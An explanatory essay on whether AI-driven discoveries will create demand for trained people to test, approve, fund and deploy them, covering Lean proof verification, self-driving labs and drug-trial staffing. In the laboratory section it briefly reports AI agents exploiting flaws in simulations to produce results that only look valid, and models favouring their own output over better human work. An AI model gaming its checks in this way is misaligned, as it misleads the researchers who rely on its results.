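# Will scientific breakthroughs made with AI need many trained people to test, approve, pay for and use them?

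## The claim, and the steps between a discovery and its use

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce mathematical proofs, designs for drugs and proteins, and recipes for battery materials, in many fields faster than anyone can test them. Much of this output consists of candidates, which are molecules, materials, designs or hypotheses that look promising but that nobody has yet tested enough to rely on. Turning a candidate into a product in ordinary use usually takes years of testing, paperwork, factory work and bargaining over money, and people with long training do much of that work today. Some people argue that if AI produces many more candidates, there will also be much more work in checking them, getting them approved, paying for them and putting them into use, and that this work will need many highly trained people. Others expect AI to take over much of this work too, or to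 make some of it unnecessary.

### Two candidates on their way to a user

Suppose an AI system has designed a molecule for a pill that should slow the scarring of diseased kidneys, and a small company owns the design. The company makes a few grams and tests them on cells, then usually on animals. This is the start of validation, which means testing whether a candidate does what its makers claim, by computer, in a laboratory or in people. The company also gives animals much larger doses to learn what the molecule damages and at what level. Trials in people follow, in phases. The first phase takes in 20 to 100 people and lasts several months, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the last phase is far larger.

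Suppose the pill works. The company now seeks approval, a regulator's permission to sell or use a product. The FDA's *Step 4*, part of its guide for patients, describes the procedure. The application must include reports on every study, and the agency can refuse to review an incomplete one. If the application is complete, a review team has six to ten months to decide. The FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* lists the members: a project manager, a medical officer for the clinical studies, a toxicology specialist for the animal studies, a statistician, a clinical pharmacologist who looks at how the body absorbs and clears the drug, and chemists, biologists and microbiologists for its composition and manufacture. A supervisor in each discipline reviews the work again. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data, and the FDA also inspects the factory. A senior official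 makes the final decision.

Approval alone does not get the pill to a patient. Until now the company has relied on development money, which investors, firms and public funders spend on testing a candidate before anyone can buy it. It now depends on purchase budgets, the money that health systems, insurers, firms or households have available for the finished product. If an insurer agrees to cover the pill and a factory can make it in quantity, deployment begins. Deployment means making, delivering and using the product in ordinary practice, and the first ordinary user is a patient who collects a prescription.

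The battery material is a powder for the positive electrode of a lithium-ion cell. An AI system has picked it from a great many possible compositions because it should store more energy. A laboratory bakes a few grams, builds coin-sized cells, and charges and discharges them for months to see how fast they fade. Testers then heat, crush, overcharge and short-circuit larger cells, because a cell that holds more energy can also release more of it in a fire. No single agency has the FDA's role here. Chemical regulators may want data on the powder, anyone who ships lithium cells has to show that the design passes transport tests, and the finished car needs its own safety certification. A factory then has to make the powder by the tonne, with the same purity in every batch. A cell maker or a carmaker decides whether to pay for it, and the first ordinary user is a driver who has probably never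 heard of it.

| Step | Who does it for the drug | Who does it for the battery material |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | Medicinal chemists, cell biologists, laboratory technicians, trial physicians, research nurses, statisticians | Computational chemists, electrochemists, laboratory technicians |
| Safety testing | Toxicologists, veterinarians, animal technicians, drug-safety physicians | Battery test engineers, fire-safety specialists |
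| Approval | Regulatory-affairs staff at the company; reviewers and inspectors at the agency | Compliance engineers, chemical-safety assessors, certifiers at test houses |
| Manufacture | Process chemists, quality engineers, plant operators | Process engineers, quality engineers, plant operators |
| Payment | Investment analysts, health economists, insurers' pharmacists | Investment analysts, purchasing engineers at cell makers and carmakers |
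| Use | Prescribing doctors, pharmacists, nurses | Vehicle engineers, mechanics, recyclers |

For this claim, trained people are those whose tasks need years of specialist education or supervised practice, such as toxicologists and health economists. The table also includes plant operators, many of whom learn their jobs much faster. A successful product may create more jobs for plant operators than for any other group in the table.

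### Four claims in one

The prediction that AI's discoveries will need many trained people contains four separate statements:

- (a) The steps remain necessary.
- (b) People, and not AI, must do them.
- (c) Those people must be highly trained.
- (d) Their number will be large.

Evidence for one of these does not necessarily prove the others, though people often present it as if it did. For example, a law requiring a physician to oversee every trial would support (b) and (c) but leave (d) open, because one physician with good software might oversee twenty trials.

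The full prediction, which covers validation, deployment and budgeting, does not seem to appear in any single published source. The economist Tyler Cowen comes closest. In *Seven Ways to Avoid Losing Your Job to AI*, Cowen (2026) recommends working in the biomedical sector because AI will propose many more drugs, treatments and devices, most of them will fail, and someone will have to "test them, verify them, explain them to patients" and accept legal liability for them. He expects demand for clinical trials to "skyrocket", and would not be surprised if healthcare grew from slightly below 20 percent of the US economy now to more than 30 percent in several decades. He had made the point about testing and regulation more briefly in a February interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026).

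Cowen clearly asserts (a) and expects job growth, which is one version of (d). He gives two reasons for (b). Robots, he writes, are very far from taking over laboratories, and people will not always let AI take the lead with regulators, even where it could handle some of the dealings. The first reason depends on what machines can do, so it could soon be out of date. The second is a prediction about what people will allow, so better machines alone would not overturn it. Cowen does not discuss who will budget for the products, and he never says that the new testers need long training. His healthcare figure is a share of spending, which includes hospital beds and home care as well as trials.

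In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Ryan Cory-Wright, who teaches analytics at Imperial College London, makes a narrower case that covers only validation. Cory-Wright calls verification the new bottleneck and notes that it often depends on human expertise, but also recommends automating the checks wherever possible. If that succeeded, it would weaken (b).

The philosopher Alessandra Buccella gives a more principled defence of (b) in Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*. Buccella argues that AI models get information about the world only from data that people prepare, and that science's authority comes from human goals, debate and shared standards. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could not have worked without the protein structures that earlier researchers had determined. Even if all of this is right, it doesn't establish how many scientists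 are needed. A few thousand people could set the goals and argue over the standards. It is also hard to see how the argument would apply to the later steps, such as running a furnace or negotiating with an insurer.

Even if (c) is true, (d) may not be. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists Autor and Thompson (2026) warn against assuming that every occupation exposed to AI will shrink, because some will grow when the work comes to need less expertise. In the drug trial, for example, software could let a nurse who has taken a short course do what a specialist physician does now. Employment in trials might then rise while demand for specialists fell, so (d) would be true of workers in general but not of trained people.

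### What "large" could mean

"Large" has at least two readings: more trained people than work in these jobs today, or many trained people for each discovery. An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each approved drug takes 1,000 person-years of trained work, including work on drugs that fail, and ten drugs are approved each year, for a total of 10,000 person-years. If AI halves the work per drug and quadruples the number of drugs, the total doubles to 20,000, although each discovery needs half as many people. If the work per drug stays at 1,000 person-years but funders pay for only five drugs a year, half the jobs disappear, although each discovery needs as many people as before.

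The two measures have tended to rise together. The White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026) reports that the number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s. The whole US scientific workforce has grown more than sevenfold over half a century, according to Google DeepMind (2024). For drugs, the White House report counts money instead of people. It says that the number of new drugs per billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, has fallen about eightyfold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. At that rate an eightyfold fall would take about 57 years, so the figure probably describes the period up to about 2007. Spending per drug is a poor measure of staff per drug, since it also covers equipment, materials and capital. Still, the record gives some support to the "many per discovery" reading, at least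 for discoveries that people made without much help from AI.

### Three ways the claim could fail

AI might do the checking. It already does much of it in mathematics and in the search for better computer programs, because a machine can verify a proposed solution at almost no cost. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Zitnik expects AI in biomedicine to continuously review hypotheses against results while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. Choosing takes skill, but one person can choose for a great many experiments, particularly if a self-driving laboratory, in which software selects experiments and robots carry them out, does the bench work. So (b) could stay true for the most important decisions and (d) could still be false.

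Better candidates might need less checking. Part of the saving would come from a higher success rate, the share of candidates entering a stage of testing that go on to the next. If one candidate in ten gets through human trials, companies test nine failures for every approved drug; if one in two does, they test only one. The rest of the saving depends on the rules. *AI in Medicine* (2026), from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, proposes that regulators name the uncertainty behind each major demand for evidence, accept validated models or smaller studies where those can resolve it, and insist on a randomised human trial only where nothing else can. How much work this would save depends on how often a model can resolve the uncertainty. A higher success rate could also lead companies to run more trials in total, because drug development would become a better investment and might attract more money.

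Money might instead limit how many candidates anyone tests. A company that can afford three trials runs three, whether it has ten candidates or ten thousand. AI then improves the choice of candidates but creates no new jobs. A backlog of untested ideas is therefore weaker evidence of future jobs than it first appears. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of the researchers reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, but a backlog creates vacancies only when somebody pays to clear it. The essay *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists* adds that scientists' attention is limited too, so real breakthroughs could go unrecognised among millions of AI-written papers. (a), (b) and (c) could therefore all be true without any rise in hiring.

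### How long it takes and how many people it takes

People who argue about this often confuse how long a discovery takes to reach practice, called the adoption lag, with how many people that takes. A long lag does not imply a large staff. If a trial has to follow patients for two years, it lasts two years whether the clinic employs three nurses or thirty. Ten people working for ten years and a hundred people working for one year both put in a hundred person-years. Joseph Krause, who runs the materials company Radical AI, writes of a "decade tax" on new materials. *New materials can cost 10 years and up to $100 million* (Krause, 2026) gives those figures for what it can take to discover one. His company has an interest in making the old way look slow. Even if his figures are right, we can't work out the number of chemists from a duration and a cost.

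Making research faster can require more people. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses a company founded on the idea that AI will accelerate drug discovery. Its speedup came from reorganising the laboratory, with its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. The company pays the veterinarians to wait for part of the day so that experiments aren't delayed, which may well increase its payroll. Blekhman complains that when university administrators hear that AI will speed up science, they conclude that they can expect more output from fewer people.

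The main camps differ partly in whether they talk about time or work. AI companies mostly talk about time. OpenAI offers, in *Advancing the next era of national science*, to help "compress decades of scientific progress into years". *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* (Puri, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecasts much the same for medicine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who defend the view of AI as a "normal technology", also talk largely about time, and argue that AI will spread through the economy at the pace of earlier technologies. Cowen and Cory-Wright talk about work, and expect abundant ideas to make testing and judgement more valuable. Reformers such as those at the Petrie-Flom Center want to change how much evidence regulators ask for, which could alter both the time and the work. Buccella and others who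 think science is essentially human defend a role for people, whatever the pace. Some of these positions are compatible. If the kidney pill reached patients in four years instead of ten, and trial clinics were hiring more staff than ever, OpenAI and Cowen could both claim to have been right.

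## Checking whether an AI-generated result is true

Mathematical proofs are the easiest AI results to check. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, in which every definition and step has one fixed meaning, and a program then tests the steps. Most mathematicians who do this use a language called Lean. According to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, Lean's main attraction is its library, Mathlib, which already holds a large body of checked mathematics that an author can build on. Taylor adds that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now have a paper checked in Lean.

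### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, "m is even" means that m = a + a for some whole number a. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author has to produce such a number for the sum. If the two numbers are m = a + a and n = b + b, that number is a + b, and the author must show that (a + a) + (b + b) equals (a + b) + (a + b), using rules of addition already in Mathlib. A small program called the kernel then checks that each rule gives the line the author says it gives. It rejects the proof if the author offers a − b instead of a + b. The kernel applies the same few rules to three lines or to millions, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

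On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to how prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero is a complex number with real part 1/2. Stating the hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean takes a couple of lines, but the proof is 17 million lines long.

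The people who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Their announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists the checks behind this. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools had compared the theorem that the code proves with Mathlib's statement, in case the two only looked similar. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a proof that they cannot accept a false one.

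Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checker took 3 minutes 15 seconds on a machine with 64 threads, and that another took just under 28 minutes. By comparison, specialists can take years to evaluate a new result by reading it, as Anthropic pointed out when it published a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, both ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so AI helped to run the checkers as well as to find the proof. This doesn't require anyone to trust Claude, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

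### What mathematicians still had to do

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little harm, because no proof of a false statement would pass. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse, since Lean would accept a proof of it and the author could announce a theorem that nobody had proved.

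Buzzard considers this check easy for a Lean expert in most cases, but not all. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. To be sure that the formal statement is right, one has to read about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote. Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 "sporadic" groups, the exceptions in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

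The same problem came up with the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. According to Buzzard, around 45 percent came with Lean code, although his count of 290 theorems with code would be nearer 40 percent. In about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to expect that the remaining checks would fail. But when he wrote in November, more than a month after the release, nobody had run them systematically. OpenAI's model had needed an average of about three hours per result. OpenAI has withdrawn three papers over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

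Explaining the Riemann proof is taking much longer than verifying it did, even with AI's help. Madhavapeddy (2026) writes in *Was software just always too complex for humans?* that nobody yet understood how the proof worked when the Lean community certified it. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page draft guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, but does not fully prove any of the thirteen. Anthropic staff and Claude also cut the Lean proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days.

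How much people need to understand a proof that a computer has checked is partly a matter of taste. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician writing in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes results that Lean has checked, but regards that belief as an appeal to authority. He would say he knew the results to be true only after studying them himself. A physicist or cryptographer who just wants to use a theorem can do so without studying its proof. The work of understanding proofs therefore depends on whether universities and funders want to pay for it. Buzzard's grant, for example, paid him to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Claude did so in 11 days. He still has work to do because the grant also commits him to adding basic number theory to Mathlib and building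 a guide through the modern proof for human readers, which he doubts Anthropic will write.

Somebody also has to decide which results are worth having. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by seven Lean specialists, raises concerns about calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as fast as possible. It argues that a badly planned effort would waste resources and probably do lasting damage, and that people should coordinate the work. Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on mathematics, can imagine mathematicians keeping only two tasks: understanding what machines discover and deciding which questions to pursue. Both need long training, but neither obviously needs more mathematicians than there are now.

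### Proofs about software

Programs can be proved correct in much the same way. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program of a computer, unrelated to Lean's kernel). Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify it, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In October, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs share.

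The statements Claude proved came from "fuzzing" tests that programmers had already written for these libraries. Such tests feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how software turned the tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program through a memory error. The proofs came to about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

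Fifteen people signed Anthropic's announcement. If all of them had worked on it full-time for a year, probably a large overestimate, they would have spent about six weeks per library. The comparison with seL4 still makes Claude's result look better than it is, because the seL4 team proved far more. Their proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas a compression library could pass Claude's test while scrambling every file, as long as it never crashed.

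Closing that gap means writing down what each program is supposed to do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this has become the bottleneck now that proofs take much less work. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells help with writing specifications, so they would gain if customers agreed. They also report that AI lets them take on projects that were out of reach a few years ago. If that is common, easier proofs could create more work for people who write specifications, even though each proof needs far fewer hours.

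### Results that need a laboratory

Somebody has to make and test a new drug or protein, because no kernel can check it. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a study of how AI is changing scientific work. The team surveyed 637 scientists, analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and listed more than 2,600 specialised scientific models.

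Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44 percent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards experiments and data collection. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey team recruited scientists through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented, and 77 percent of the sample used AI frequently or intensively. The survey is therefore better evidence about scientists who have taken up AI than about scientists in general. The answers are also impressions, and a scientist may feel that the backlog has grown simply because an AI system keeps suggesting things to try.

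Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 percent spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. A researcher who saves ten hours a week might spend three of them looking for mistakes. This is skilled work, but the scientists doing it are the same ones who were doing the research before, and more than half of them keep at least three-quarters of the time they save. The figures don't show that anyone hired an extra person to check, so they don't support the idea that AI creates a need for more trained people.

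In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give two reasons not to replace laboratory tests with computer analysis. First, old data, such as health records, show which things occurred together under past conditions. Without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from them what caused what, or what would happen under new conditions. Second, simulations let researchers change something and see the effect, but they are often crude, and AI systems are good at finding solutions that exploit their flaws. An AI agent told to find a stable molecule may find one that is stable only in the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to discard weak candidates before anyone spends money on laboratory tests. Even then, a huge number of candidates can remain. DeepMind's GNoME, for instance, predicted millions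 of new crystals.

Gary Peltz at Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He picked two, drawing on the literature and decades of experience. Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, picked three. The laboratory then tested all five on live human liver cells. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and also encouraged liver cells to regenerate, as Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts.

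This result is striking, but the test was very small. If two of the five drugs work, picking three at random would include both about 30 percent of the time. A result in cells also doesn't show that a drug works in patients, so clinical trials would still have to follow. Co-Scientist replaced some of Peltz's reading and judgement, but none of the work with the cells.

In another example from Google DeepMind, José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. They had found, but not yet published, that the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to enter new species. When Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, it returned five explanations within two days, with the right one ranked first. Google DeepMind reckons that such a hint at the start would have saved the team years, and it might well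 have. But Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only because his laboratory had already tested it. Without those experiments, he would have had five plausible explanations still to test.

**Proteins that stick to a target.** In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models, which are general-purpose language models, can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. OpenAI worked with the protein company Onava on the experiments. The announcement, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, reports laboratory evidence of binding for all five targets. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), says that 35 of 322 designs bound, or 10.9 percent.

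That means the laboratory made and tested about nine proteins for each one that worked. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a 19 percent success rate, or about five tests per success, though comparisons across different experiments are only rough. GPT-6 did far better on an easier task, redesigning the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments. Of the 182 redesigned versions, 128 bound, or 70 percent, which is about 1.4 tests per success.

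So with the same family of AI models, hard tasks can take about six times as much laboratory work per success as easy ones. Better models will probably push more tasks towards the 70 percent end. A medicine also has to do more than bind to its target. A protein can bind tightly and have no useful effect, or also bind to something else in the body.

### Self-driving laboratories

If AI can't avoid the experiments, robots may be able to do them, and they already do some kinds of lab work much faster than people. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) collects published examples. One automated chemistry system that handles 16 samples at a time ran 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand, at about half a day each, would take one chemist 344 days. Another system picks out 2,000 bacterial colonies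 an hour, more than twenty times faster than people do.

Most of this gain comes from doing many things at once and working through the night. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore warn against comparing a robot with one person doing experiments one after another, when an ordinary laboratory may already have automated equipment. Delays in other steps can also cancel out the gain. One team that used AI and automated testing to improve a protein took six months, including time spent waiting for deliveries, on a project that would normally take six to twelve. The team thought continuous operation could, at best, have reduced this to one or two weeks.

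These laboratories still cannot run many biology experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments one can automate are still mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automation also cannot shorten the time cells take to divide. Researchers who use a remote automated laboratory struggle to work out why an experiment failed, and they lose some freedom to change direction partway through, which matters in exploratory research.

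Automated laboratories are also expensive, and Zou says existing ones cost too much for many purposes. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, and Britain already has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Google DeepMind, which is building its own automated laboratory, expects expansion to cost more than any single institution can afford, and wants governments to pay for shared facilities. It has an obvious interest in that funding, since it sells the AI that would generate the ideas, but the equipment is still expensive.

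These reports cover speed and output but include little about staffing. The robots did 344 days of manual chemistry, roughly a year and a half of one person's work, in just over a week. But engineers had to build the system, chemists had to adapt their methods to it, and somebody has to refill and repair it. This added work could outweigh the labor saved on a short project, but probably would not at a facility that runs all year. Each experiment there would then need fewer technicians and a little more engineering. Whether such facilities employ more people depends on how many additional experiments funders pay for.

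### How much faster the whole project could go

Hebenstreit and colleagues tried to estimate how much AI could speed up a whole research project, from reading the literature to publication. Based on their review, they assumed that the AI systems of 2025 could make both mental and physical tasks about twice as fast. For advanced future systems, they assumed speedups of up to 100 times for mental tasks and 25 times for physical ones, which they took from the upper range of published cases. They then divided the time that AI could shorten by these factors and added back the time set by biology, such as how long cells take to grow, using a three-year project as their example.

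| Months needed for | Without AI | Twice as fast | 100 times (mental) and 25 times (physical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, planning, analysis, writing | 24 | 12 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory work that can speed up | 9 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Waiting for biology | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 19.5 | 3.6 |

The project becomes ten times faster overall, and waiting then takes up 83 percent of it. The speedup depends heavily on the wait being only three months. If the team studied ageing and had to follow mice for 24 months, the same project would take 57 months without AI and almost 25 with the most advanced AI, making it only about 2.3 times faster. The labour would still fall sharply, because the 33 months of thinking and bench work would again shrink to less than one. People would have to look after the mice, but few would need to be scientists.

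Eight senior biomedical researchers compared the larger estimates of AI speedups with projects they had led. All seven who answered on experiment design thought a hundredfold speedup was too much to expect. Seven of the eight said the same about generating hypotheses, and seven also thought the estimate for carrying out experiments was too high. One pointed out that there is a limit to how quickly blood can be taken from 200 people. The researchers were more willing to believe in big gains for paperwork, such as ethics applications and manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb the new tools to limit the gains at least moderately, while most thought the need for human strategic direction would limit them only slightly or not at all.

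Eight people are too few to settle anything, and because they answered in 2025, their doubts about what AI can think of are already weaker evidence than their doubts about blood samples. The estimates they criticised, factors of 25 and 100, also have problems. They come from 20 reported speedups, some of which the systems' builders measured themselves on tasks that suited the systems. These speedups are weak evidence of how much faster a whole project would go.

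Some of the slowest stages involve little work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review of a paper took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. If AI did the reviewing overnight, it would cut the wait by about four months but save only a few hours of expert labour per paper.

### Choosing what to test

Because experiments are slow and expensive, a good method for ranking ideas before testing them is valuable, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. In the protein work, specialised AI models already selected which designs went to the laboratory. Those models can learn from large collections of known protein structures and sequences. Choosing between whole lines of research is a different skill, and there is much less data to learn it from.

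AI safety research provides some evidence on that skill. In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads pairs of research proposals and picks the better one. The best model agreed with the experts' choices on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for a human. Guessing would give 50 percent, and with only 92 pairs a score of 60 percent is barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

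TASTE is limited as a guide to discovery because its right answers are expert opinions. Nobody carried out all the proposals to see which succeeded, so a model that disagreed with the experts could sometimes have been right. When Co-Scientist disagreed with Peltz, for example, tests on liver cells showed that Co-Scientist was right.

Results from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, make the low scores harder to dismiss. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people,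 which is a serious fault in a system that has to choose which of its own ideas to test by experiment.

Epoch's staff analyse data, and a model that is poor at their work might still be good at choosing molecules. For now, though, a laboratory that lets a language model choose its experiments has good reason to have an experienced scientist review the list. One person could probably review 322 protein designs in a few days, while making and testing them would take a laboratory much longer.

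## Testing a drug in people

Suppose the pill for scarred kidneys has worked in cells and the company now wants to give it to people. The company first has to work out a dose that is unlikely to hurt anyone, mostly by testing the pill in animals.

Toxicologists usually test a drug in two species, a rodent such as the rat and a larger animal such as the dog. They give groups of animals different doses. Technicians weigh the animals and take blood, and pathologists later examine the organs under a microscope. For example, the highest harmless dose might be 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight in rats and 10 in dogs. Small animals generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram than large ones, so a standard method is to divide the rat dose by 6.2 and the dog dose by 1.8. That gives human equivalents of 8.1 and 5.6 milligrams per kilogram. The company takes the lower figure and divides it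 by ten for safety, so a person who weighs 60 kilograms would start on about 33 milligrams.

The animals have to take the drug for at least as long as people will in the next trial. A few weeks can be enough before a short first trial. But patients would take the kidney pill for years, so the company will later need studies of about six months in rats and nine months in dogs. AI can reduce the number of bad molecules that get this far. *From Virtual Molecules to Clinical Trials* (Cuffari, 2026) describes ChemMORT, a tool that predicts how a molecule will behave in the body and helps chemists improve it.

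### What each phase is for

The sizes and lengths of the three phases below come from the FDA's guide for patients. The costs are only orders of magnitude.

| Stage | Main question | People taking part | Length | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety studies | What does the drug damage, and at what dose? | None | Weeks to nine months or more per study | Millions of dollars |
| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate, and how does the body absorb and clear it? | 20 to 100 | Several months | Millions |
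| Phase 2 | Does the drug seem to help patients, and at what dose? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years | Tens of millions |
| Phase 3 | Does it help more than a placebo or an existing drug, and are the side effects acceptable? | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | Tens to hundreds of millions |

Phase 1 often takes place in a single clinic, where healthy volunteers stay overnight and nurses take blood every few hours. Phase 3 usually involves dozens of hospitals. At each one, a physician called the investigator is responsible for the patients. Research nurses give the treatment and take measurements, and a coordinator finds patients, books visits and enters data. A computer assigns patients to the drug or the comparison at random, and in most large trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which.

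The company or its contractor employs monitors who visit the hospitals and compare the trial's data with the medical records. It also needs data managers, drug-safety physicians, and statisticians, who decide how to analyse the results before anyone sees them. An independent safety board, mostly physicians with at least one statistician, reviews each group's results during the trial. The board can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is doing harm or the results already show that it works.

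### How many people one trial takes

The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug designed with AI, should enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China, or about seven per centre, and treat them for 52 weeks, according to Respiratory Therapy. Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein that the drug acts on, and then to design the molecule.

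The hours in the estimate below are assumptions, and a real trial could easily take half or twice as many. A person-year is 1,700 hours.

| Work | Assumed time | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' visits | 12 visits per patient, 6 staff hours per visit | 14 |
| Opening and closing the centres | 300 hours per centre | 8 |
| Monitoring | 20 hours per centre per month, for 18 months | 10 |
| Central team (management, data, statistics, safety, writing) | 12 people for two and a half years | 30 |
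| Total | | 62 |

If five people at each centre spend some time on the trial, almost 250 people work on it. But 62 person-years of work over two and a half years equal only about 25 full-time jobs. Few of these would be doctors' jobs, because if a doctor spends one hour at each visit, the visits take just over two person-years of doctors' time. A boom in trials could therefore involve many trained people without creating nearly as many full-time jobs.

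The estimate also shows that staff time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of patients. Doubling the patients at the same 47 centres would add about 14 person-years, or 22 percent, while doubling the centres as well would increase the total by about half. Companies often open more centres because they can't find enough patients at the existing ones, so slow recruitment can create more work for monitors as well as delaying the trial.

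### How AI-discovered drugs have done

In 2024, Boston Consulting Group published the first analysis of AI-discovered drugs in trials. Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024) reports that 80 to 90 percent of them succeeded in Phase 1, compared with 40 to 65 percent of other drugs. About 40 percent of the AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 2.

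*Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* reports that 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed Phase 1 by December 2023, 21 of them successfully. Only ten had completed Phase 2, four of them successfully. With so few drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 97 percent in Phase 1 and from 12 to 74 percent in Phase 2. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the good Phase 1 result. The Phase 2 result is compatible with AI-discovered drugs doing worse than other drugs, about as well, or much better.

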